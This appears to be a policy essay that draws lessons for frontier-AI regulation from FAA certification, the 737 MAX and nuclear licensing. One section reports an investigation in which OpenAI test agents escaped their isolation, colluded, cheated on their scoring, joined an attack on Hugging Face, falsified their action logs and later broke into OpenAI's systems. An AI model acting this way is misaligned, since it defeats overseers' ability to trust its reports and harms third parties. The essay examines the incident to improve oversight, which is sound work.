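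A revenue test can go out of date slowly and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI reportedly earned about $28 million in 2022. When it released GPT-4 the following March, it was the world's leading AI developer, but its revenue would have been far too low to make it a "large frontier developer" under SB 53, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence and plans to sell nothing until it succeeds. A spending test would cover such a company. Anthropic's June framework includes one as an alternative to the revenue test, but the FRONTIER Act requires audits only of developers that meet both tests, so a company with no sales would be exempt however much it spent.

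## What aviation regulation shows

Aviation regulators have dealt with rules that go out of date for almost a century. The US government approved its first aircraft type, the Buhl Airster biplane, in 1927, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still approves airliners in broadly the same way. Amodei and other supporters of an AI agency cite this system, which combines fixed rules with extensive official judgment, as a model. Flying has become extremely safe under it, but the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes.

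### How an aircraft type becomes legal to fly

The FAA approves a design once, and the manufacturer can then build as many copies as it likes. FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* divides the approval into five phases. The whole life of a design, including what happens after approval, goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles the certification basis, which FAA's *How it Works* describes as the exact benchmarks the design has to meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application, which for an airliner stays valid for five years.
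2. The two sides agree on how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each requirement, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
3. The manufacturer does the work. Its engineers bend a wing to 150% of the greatest load they expect in service. Volunteers have to get out of a full, dark cabin within 90 seconds, using half the exits. Engineers also have to show that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it is.
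4. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
5. The manufacturer gets a production certificate if it can build the design accurately, and each finished aircraft gets an airworthiness certificate of its own.
6. If a dangerous fault appears later, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of that type. Nobody may fly one that doesn't comply.

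The fixed certification basis matters a lot to a company that may spend $10 billion on a new airliner before delivering one. An AI developer would like the same protection for a long training run. But officials still have plenty of discretion. The FAA (2022) tells its certification staff to supplement its written instructions with "good judgment" because the instructions can't cover every situation.

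Approving a design is only part of an aviation regulator's job. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing, so the FAA limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing could build each month.

### Designs the rules did not foresee

Sometimes a manufacturer designs a feature that the rule writers did not anticipate. The FAA can then issue a special condition, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?* (2024) defines as a regulation for one particular aircraft design. The condition must make the new feature as safe as the existing rules make ordinary ones.

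In May 1999, the FAA proposed extra requirements for the MD-17, a planned civilian version of a military transport (*Special Conditions*, 1999). The aircraft got extra lift by blowing engine exhaust onto its wing flaps, and the rules for large aircraft had no adequate standards for that. The public had about six weeks to comment.

A finding of equivalent safety lets a manufacturer achieve the purpose of an existing rule in a different way. For example, if a rule required two warning lights, the FAA could accept a screen that warned pilots just as reliably.

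A special condition applies to one company's product, as the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic did. But the FAA publishes the text of the condition and its reasons for it, and outsiders can object before it becomes final. An AI regulator could treat a model with a surprising new ability the same way, though it would often have to move faster than six weeks.

How well a special condition works depends on how well the regulator and the manufacturer understand the technology. In 2007 the FAA wrote one for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's new 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries did so in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate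 oversight by the FAA.

Special conditions also accumulate. In 2026 the FAA proposed to add the ones it issues most often to its general rules for large aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. Manufacturers had been going through a special procedure for features that had become common.

### The rewrite of Part 23

The Part 23 rules for small aircraft had a worse version of this problem. They prescribed design details, so a company with a better idea often had to ask for special treatment, which delayed some safety equipment. Avionics Magazine's *FAA Issues New Part 23 Rule* (2016) reports that Congress directed the FAA by statute in 2012 and 2013 to make such improvements easier to approve.

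The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced prescriptive requirements with goals for aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats and a weight of up to 19,000 pounds. The old rules generally required a single-engine aircraft to be able to fly as slowly as 61 knots without stalling, so that its occupants had a good chance of surviving a forced landing. The new rules don't specify a speed, but they require the design to protect the occupants in an emergency landing and the manufacturer to show how it does so.

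A company can propose its own method of showing that an airplane meets the FAA's safety requirements, or it can use a technical standard the FAA has accepted. A committee of ASTM International, a private standards body, writes most of these standards with help from the industry and the FAA. The FAA kept the required level of safety the same in most areas and raised it for icing and for loss of control, which kills many private pilots.

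Congress had wanted the new rule by the end of 2015, but the FAA published it in December 2016, and it took effect the following August. Updates have been easier since then, because the FAA can accept a revised ASTM standard by publishing a notice, without rewriting the regulation. It did so in 2022, 2024 and 2025. For the May 2024 notice, FAA officials reviewed ASTM's standards as a way to comply with 65 sections of Part 23 and accepted only some of them without changes. The FAA therefore still needed engineers who could judge the committee's work.

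An AI statute could divide the work in much the same way. But the ASTM committee had decades of agreed methods for testing small aircraft to draw on, while a committee on frontier models would first have to invent most of its methods.

### How much safer flying has become

Between 1968 and 1977, about one airline passenger worldwide died for every 350,000 who boarded. Between 2018 and 2022, the figure was one in 13.7 million, a nearly 40-fold drop in risk, according to a 2024 study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. In the United States, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Disasters still happen, as in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

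Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement regulation caused, because no country has let airlines fly large jets without regulation. Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, credited certification with "a major role" in his covering letter to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA. That seems reasonable, but jet engines are also far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, pilots now practise emergencies in simulators, and airlines have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes.

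The effects of regulation and invention on aviation safety are hard to separate. In the late 1960s the engineer Don Bateman developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA made airlines install it in the 1970s, and such crashes became much rarer. Bateman's later version used a digital map to detect terrain ahead, and some airlines bought it before the FAA required it. The FAA's rules put both devices into the aircraft of airlines that might otherwise have waited.

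Barnett and Torra also found that passengers in the riskiest group of countries were more than 30 times as likely to die on a flight as those in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so differences in aircraft design can't explain most of this gap. Training, maintenance, airports and day-to-day supervision matter a great deal, and all of them tend to be better in richer countries. This suggests that approving an AI model before release wouldn't be enough to make it safe, and that a regulator should also look at how companies use it.

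### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. By 2011 Boeing was considering replacing it with an entirely new aircraft, but then American Airlines told the company that it was about to buy hundreds of jets from Airbus, which was offering a version of an existing model with more efficient engines. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 as well. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

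The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a 1967 design. Boeing applied for an amended type certificate, which builds on an existing approval. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, changed parts must normally meet the latest requirements, but the manufacturer can ask for exceptions, for instance where compliance would be impractical. Unchanged parts can stay under older rules. Boeing listed 201 significant changes, and the MAX was held to a mixture of requirements dating from 1967 to 2012.

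Boeing won an exception for the 737 MAX from the modern rule on warning systems. Since 1982, most new airliners have had a central display that helps pilots decide which of several alarms to deal with first. Adding one to the MAX would have been expensive and required more training for 737 pilots. An internal Boeing presentation from 2012 suggested asking finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story" for the FAA. The FAA accepted that the change was impractical.

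The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight, and again after the pilots had corrected it.

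Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns, then made it much more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds, but didn't update all the safety documents to match. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing officials mentioned MCAS to the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but didn't emphasise it. Boeing also kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on pilots reacting within four seconds. Boeing didn't give the FAA this result, and wasn't required to.

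The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the aircraft landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but didn't mention how the crew had stopped the nose from dropping. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

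Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on how pilots should respond, but it didn't name MCAS. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. By then the MAX had crashed twice in somewhat more than half a million flights, about ten times the rate for airliners in general.

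### What the reviews found

The official reviews agree that Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the certification process before the crashes. In its February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The ten-authority panel concluded that meeting every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety", because parts of a complex aircraft can interact in ways that no rule covers.

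By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work, including plans that covered MCAS, to Boeing's own employees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The House committee's staff called the outcome regulatory capture, and found several cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

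The ten-authority panel was more sympathetic to delegation. Most aviation regulators delegate, and the panel thought it could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA's Boeing office had too few experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing was checking it properly. There were signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

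The reviewers disagreed about the use of the old certificate. The panel thought the Changed Product Rule worked for individual changes but missed their combined effect. A committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation thought that treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. The committee may be right about MCAS, since Boeing could also have underestimated its dangers when applying for a new certificate. Its view is less convincing for the warning system, because a new type would have needed a modern one.

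AI developers also build new models from old ones. Suppose a law requires new tests whenever an update raises a model's score for dangerous abilities by more than 10%. Ten updates of 8% each would more than double the score (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16) without triggering any tests. If evaluators instead compared each update with the last fully tested version, the second update would trigger new tests because the score would have risen by about 17%. The Commerce Secretary would face the question of which version to compare against when defining a "substantial" change under the draft Great American AI Act.

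Delegation would be hard to avoid in AI too, because officials would depend on developers' knowledge. The FAA had decades of experience and thousands of safety staff, and it still lost track of one piece of software. CAISI, with its tiny budget, would be much easier to mislead, even by accident. A regulator in that position should at least require the developer to report every important change in how a safeguard works, and to let the employees who do the checking speak to officials without going through their managers.

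### The reform law of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf. It also penalises managers who interfere with those employees.

The FAA has not finished carrying out the act. It did not propose the rule detailing the disclosure duty, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, until 2024. Congress had also told the agency to improve how it handles changes to old designs. In April 2024 the FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which was still making recommendations in its *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026). More than five years after the audit, the inspector general still listed the recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as unfinished.

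Congress didn't do much better with the part it settled itself. The act barred the FAA from certifying any more airliners without a modern warning system after 27 December 2022. Boeing couldn't get two more versions of the MAX approved in time, so late that month Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The compromise may have been sensible, but Congress waived the fixed deadline as soon as it became expensive for a large manufacturer.

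### Investigators outside the FAA

An investigator who worked for the FAA would sometimes have to find fault with the FAA itself. The NTSB, which investigates crashes, began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door. The head of the FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of a binding directive. In 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 blew off near Paris, and 346 people died.

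Congress made the NTSB fully independent soon afterwards. The board can demand evidence, and it publishes its conclusions whether or not the FAA and the manufacturer like them. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on what went wrong.

Confidential reports come from people who made or noticed a mistake that didn't cause a crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction. A United crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier, but no warning had reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has run it since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports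 it within ten days.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The first major investigation of this kind in AI followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

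OpenAI had been testing thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. They looked for a way to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. They believed the scorer would check records of their actions for cheating, and some learned to falsify those records, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

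The investigators learned a great deal in a short time, but on terms that the NTSB would not accept:

| | NTSB after an airline crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | Seven agreed questions, with dates that OpenAI chose |
| Evidence | The board can demand it | OpenAI decided what to share |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site in under three weeks |
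| Published report | The board has the last word | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Safety measures | The board recommends changes | Outside the scope |

The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and OpenAI twice invited them back with more data when they pointed out gaps. But they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text. They also had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on, to analyse it.

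METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted "NTSB-level access", by law if necessary. A small investigation board with that access would be useful whether Congress created a licensing agency or wrote fixed duties into statute. The board could also examine the regulator's mistakes, which the regulator might prefer to overlook when investigating its own licence-holders.

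### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

The ten-authority panel gave five years as an example of how long a major certification programme takes. ChatGPT didn't exist five years ago. AI companies now release several important models a year and often change them after release, so an agency that copied the FAA's timetable would finish certifying models after they were obsolete.

Aircraft failures are also usually local. A crash can kill the people on board and sometimes others on the ground, but the regulator can stop the rest of the fleet from flying while investigators find the cause. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. An AI regulator could learn from small incidents in the same way, but it shouldn't wait for a first biological attack to learn about biological weapons, because the harm could be too great.

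The biggest difference between aviation and frontier AI is that engineers understand why aircraft fly and why they break. The wing of Boeing's 777 had to withstand 150% of the greatest expected load, and in a 1995 test it broke at 154%. Nobody can calculate when an AI model will start to misbehave, and a model, unlike a wing, could falsify the test records.

Even in aviation, this understanding is weakest where software, people and machinery interact. The panel found that the FAA's certification staff included very few experts in these interactions, although the interactions had been central to all recent accidents. Most of an AI regulator's work would involve interactions of this kind.

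## What nuclear regulation shows

Nuclear regulators cannot learn mainly from accidents, as aviation regulators did, because a single bad accident can force tens of thousands of people from their homes for years. Before a reactor runs, they have to judge from calculations whether it is safe enough. This makes nuclear power a closer comparison than aviation for the worst risks of frontier AI. It is also a less encouraging one, because although American reactors have a good safety record, utilities have started and finished only two new ones since the 1970s.

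### How a reactor gets its licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed nearly all of today's American reactors in two steps, first giving permission to build and then permission to operate. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes what happens:

1. The company submits a safety analysis report covering the design, the site, the accidents that might happen and the features that would prevent or contain them.
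2. NRC staff check the report against the regulations and publish their own evaluation.
3. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the application and reports to the commissioners.
4. The staff study the environmental effects, and a board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing. The NRC can then issue a construction permit.
5. During construction the company completes the design and applies for an operating licence. The staff and the committee review the plant again, and people whom it might affect can ask for another hearing.
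6. NRC inspectors watch the plant for as long as it runs.

This route, Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, produced 98% of the plants now operating, according to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*. Under it, a utility could finish building a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion, waited years for its operating licence because local officials refused to help plan an evacuation, and it never sold power commercially.

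In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, under which a company can get one licence to build and operate a plant. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before anyone loads fuel. A manufacturer can also have a standard design certified for 15 years. The NRC can reopen a certified design only if the design broke the regulations in force when it was certified, or if a change is necessary to protect the public adequately. An AI statute could give developers a similar promise, with a similar exception, for a model that had passed the published tests.

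The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. They read the operators' logbooks, watch repairs and tests, and ask employees whether anything worries them. To keep inspectors from growing too friendly with the people they inspect, the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from joining the staff's social events.

Resident inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The inspectors on site had not followed up earlier signs of corrosion. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to save the owner money.

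### Two words from 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but doesn't define it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still asks whether an application gives "reasonable assurance" of such protection. The same act gives the NRC its power to inspect plants.

Courts settled some of what "adequate protection" means. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, permit construction of a reactor near Detroit before resolving every safety question, because the commission would have to rule on safety again before the plant could operate. (Some of that reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.) In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not weigh costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may when it asks for more. Under the NRC's "backfit" rule, any such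 additional improvement to an existing plant must make the plant substantially safer and be worth its cost.

The detailed rules under this duty have changed repeatedly. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables that controlled the reactors. The NRC wrote specific fire rules in 1980 and offered a more flexible alternative in 2004. After the Fukushima accident it ordered every plant to keep portable equipment for cooling its reactors if the power failed. It justified that order as necessary for adequate protection, and Congress did not have to amend the law.

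The NRC waited until 1986 to publish a numerical goal for how safe reactors should be. For people living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the goal came to

0.001 × (5 × 10^-4) = 5 × 10^-7,

or 5 in 10 million a year. This was the kind of political choice that supporters of statutes want elected legislators to make. Congress had left it to officials for 32 years.

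The 1954 duty is good evidence that a broad requirement can last. But an engineer can learn almost nothing from the word "adequate" alone, and the NRC defined it through thousands of pages of rules, guidance and past decisions. The draft Great American AI Act uses the same word for developers' precautions against catastrophe, but for the first few years there would be no comparable rules, guidance or decisions to define it.

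### Rules for one kind of reactor

Most of the NRC's detailed rules were written for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool solid fuel in metal tubes. One rule limits the tubes to 2,200°F in an emergency and names the alloys it applies to. When a manufacturer introduced a better alloy, plants needed exemptions to use it, even though their reactors were otherwise ordinary. Some molten-salt reactors use liquid fuel and have no such tubes, so the limit can't apply to them.

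In 2019, Congress told the NRC to develop a licensing framework that would suit any reactor technology and rely on risk and performance, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The NRC (2026) approved the resulting rule, Part 53, in March and called it the first major update to reactor licensing standards since 1956. Applicants with unusual designs will no longer need exemptions from rules written for light-water reactors. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes the new rule as less prescriptive, and companies can still choose Part 50 or Part 52. Part 53 took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

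The NRC finished the new rules almost two years before the statutory deadline, but seven years after Congress ordered them. Since the 1940s, engineers had been proposing reactors that don't use light water. For most of that time, the agency had the power to fix its outdated rules, but it did so only after Congress required it to.

Politicians have continued to press the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor. The order also required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, as quoted in K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Weeks later Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners.

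The order called for complete drafts by February 2026 and final rules by November, but the NRC was still issuing large proposals months after the February deadline. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal on licensing in July, and Newsroom America reported another large proposal in September. The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final in October. It lets applicants reuse data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has tested, provided they identify any differences that could affect safety. The NRC proposed this rule in April, received 136 comments, and finalized it in under seven months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

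In November the NRC narrowed the work of its advisory committee. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on the issues that matter most for safety, such as "truly novel or noteworthy" designs. That could be a sensible use of experts' time, but somebody has to recognise a novel problem before the committee sees it.

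### NuScale's certificate

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, wanted to sell small reactors that utilities could install in groups of up to 12. It applied for a design certification on the last day of 2016. The company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application, which was about 12,000 pages long. Much of that money paid for engineering the company would have needed anyway, so the figure does not measure the cost of regulation.

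The NRC began its detailed review of NuScale's design in March 2017. The design used light water, but it still needed exemptions from the rules. For example, the rules required backup electrical supplies for safety equipment, although this reactor could cool itself without electricity. The staffing rules did not cover running 12 reactors from one control room.

In March 2020 the advisory committee pointed out a possible flaw in NuScale's design. The cooling water contained boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. After an emergency shutdown, steam would leave the boron behind and condense into water with less boron. If enough of that water flowed back into the core, the reaction might restart. NuScale changed the design slightly to keep the boron mixed, and the staff completed their safety evaluation that August.

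The technical review of NuScale's reactor took about three and a half years. The certificate is legally a regulation, and turning the approval into one took nearly two and a half years more, until January 2023. The certified design, which would have produced 50 megawatts of electricity, has never been built. By the time it was certified, NuScale was already offering a 77-megawatt version because the smaller one looked too expensive.

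The NRC reviewed the larger version faster, approving it on 29 May 2025, about 22 months after accepting the application. It used a standard design approval, which doesn't require a regulation. A group of utilities in the western United States had already cancelled NuScale's first project in November 2023, after the expected price of its power rose from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour.

The committee's discovery is a good reason to have a second group of reviewers, and the two years of paperwork that followed show why officials should be able to approve a product without writing a regulation about it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which campaigns for advanced reactors, reported NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven for the two-step route. In a later report, *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, the alliance blamed many of the longest delays on procedures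 the commission could change itself, such as the format of hearings and the order in which managers and lawyers review documents.

A reactor may run for 60 years, so a four-year review is short by comparison. A review that long would be useless for a frontier model, as would certification on the FAA's timetable.

### What made American reactors expensive

Supporters of nuclear power often blame the NRC for the rise in construction costs. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen calculated that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a typical plant by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. Regulators also changed requirements during construction, so workers had to tear out and replace what they had just installed. Cohen thought this "ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

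The economist Charles Komanoff studied 46 American reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 and found that their cost per unit of capacity rose 142% after inflation. He too blamed tighter safety requirements, but he thought many of them were justified, because engineers found new hazards as more plants ran. Komanoff could not measure regulation directly, so he used the size of the nuclear industry as a stand-in. His method would therefore also pick up anything else that grew with the industry, such as shortages of skilled welders.

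In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the "overnight" construction costs, which exclude interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors completed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, those begun in 1972 cost roughly three times as much as those begun in 1967. The accident therefore can't have started the rise, though costs went much higher afterwards. In South Korea, where one utility repeatedly built a few similar designs, costs fell, so a country can evidently regulate reactors without making each one more expensive than the last.

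Critics objected that overnight costs exclude interest and so understate the cost of delay. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at 10% interest, in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. It will owe about $220 million in interest if construction takes five years, and nearly $600 million if it takes ten.

In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT used detailed cost records for standard plant designs to trace each cost increase to changes in factors such as materials, prices and labour. More than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers produced as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

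These findings are more compatible than the debate about them suggests. A new safety rule can force managers to hire more supervisors and stop work for inspections, so some soft costs are costs of regulation. But bad management also causes delays. Construction of the two reactors that utilities did finish, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began before engineers had completed the detailed design. The reactors cost more than $30 billion, about twice the early estimate. France's Flamanville reactor, under a different regulator, cost about four times its first estimate. Regulation probably caused a large part of the rise in American costs, but no study has isolated its share.

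AI developers can expect different costs, since they can often add a safeguard to a finished model in weeks without rebuilding it. But if a regulator changed its training requirements halfway through a run, the developer might have to repeat work costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The British safety case

British regulators set goals and leave operators to work out how to meet them. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The operator of a nuclear site has to write a safety case, using evidence to argue that its plans are safe enough. The regulator looks for weaknesses in the case and can refuse permission.

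Britain extended the method to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 killed 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that operators had relied too much on complying with detailed regulations and should have to show that they controlled their hazards.

"Reasonably practicable" is stricter than Judge Hand's formula for negligence, *B* < *P* × *L*. In Britain the operator must take a precaution unless its cost, *B*, is grossly disproportionate to the expected harm, *P* × *L*:

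*B* ≤ *d* × *P* × *L*

The factor *d* is greater than one. At a 1980s inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell, safety officials suggested a factor of two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. If a company faced a one in 10,000 chance of $1 billion in damage, a factor of ten would raise the most it had to spend from Hand's $100,000 to $1 million.

AI researchers began adapting safety cases to their field in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer could make about a model: it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The British government's AI Security Institute drafted safety case templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills.

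Larch's safety case for Heron might start from the claim that the model gives beginners no serious help with making a pathogen. Larch could argue that Heron doesn't know enough, citing a trial in which beginners worked with and without it. If the trial showed that Heron did give serious help, Larch would have to argue that its safeguards block the dangerous answers, citing tests in which experts tried to get around them. A reader can see which experiment supports each claim, so a good score on one test can't hide a gap in the evidence for another claim.

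AI companies have taken up safety cases too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of capability at which a model could become dangerous without more protection. Google DeepMind has said since 2025 that it reviews a safety case before it releases a model that reaches one of these levels. But Google judges its own case, while a British reactor operator has to persuade a regulator. Britain has no similar requirement for AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed safety evidence before release and a power to stop dangerous models among the gaps in British AI regulation.

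A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and they left many hazards unexamined. AI developers would be similarly tempted to assume that a new model must be safe whenever it resembled the last one.

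The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, chaired by John Fingleton, a former head of Britain's competition authority, complained mainly of the opposite fault, excessive caution. In November 2025 it reported that Britain had become the most expensive country in the world for building nuclear projects. It blamed overlapping regulators and a culture that put process before results. Operators and regulators kept adding precautions against tiny risks because nobody could say with confidence when a risk was low enough. The taskforce wanted clearer guidance on tolerable risk and a single commission to take the final decisions. An AI law built on safety cases would need the same kind of guidance from the start. Without it, careful developers would pay for analysis with no clear stopping point, while careless ones would submit weak arguments in the hope that the regulator accepted them.

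### The industry's own inspectors

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve eighteen months earlier, luckily while running at low power, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

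The Three Mile Island accident sped up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspector programme. The commission had assigned 20 inspectors to plants in 1978, and by 1981 it had them at every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. But the president's commission on the accident warned that a huge body of regulations can itself harm safety, because companies may concentrate on complying with the rules instead of looking for danger. Dario Amodei makes much the same complaint about rigid lists of AI requirements.

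The utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), before the end of 1979. Teams that include experts from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and grade it from one to five. INPO keeps the grades from the public but announces them to the utilities' chief executives, which embarrasses the worst performer. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to between one and two a decade later, though the NRC had also tightened its oversight.

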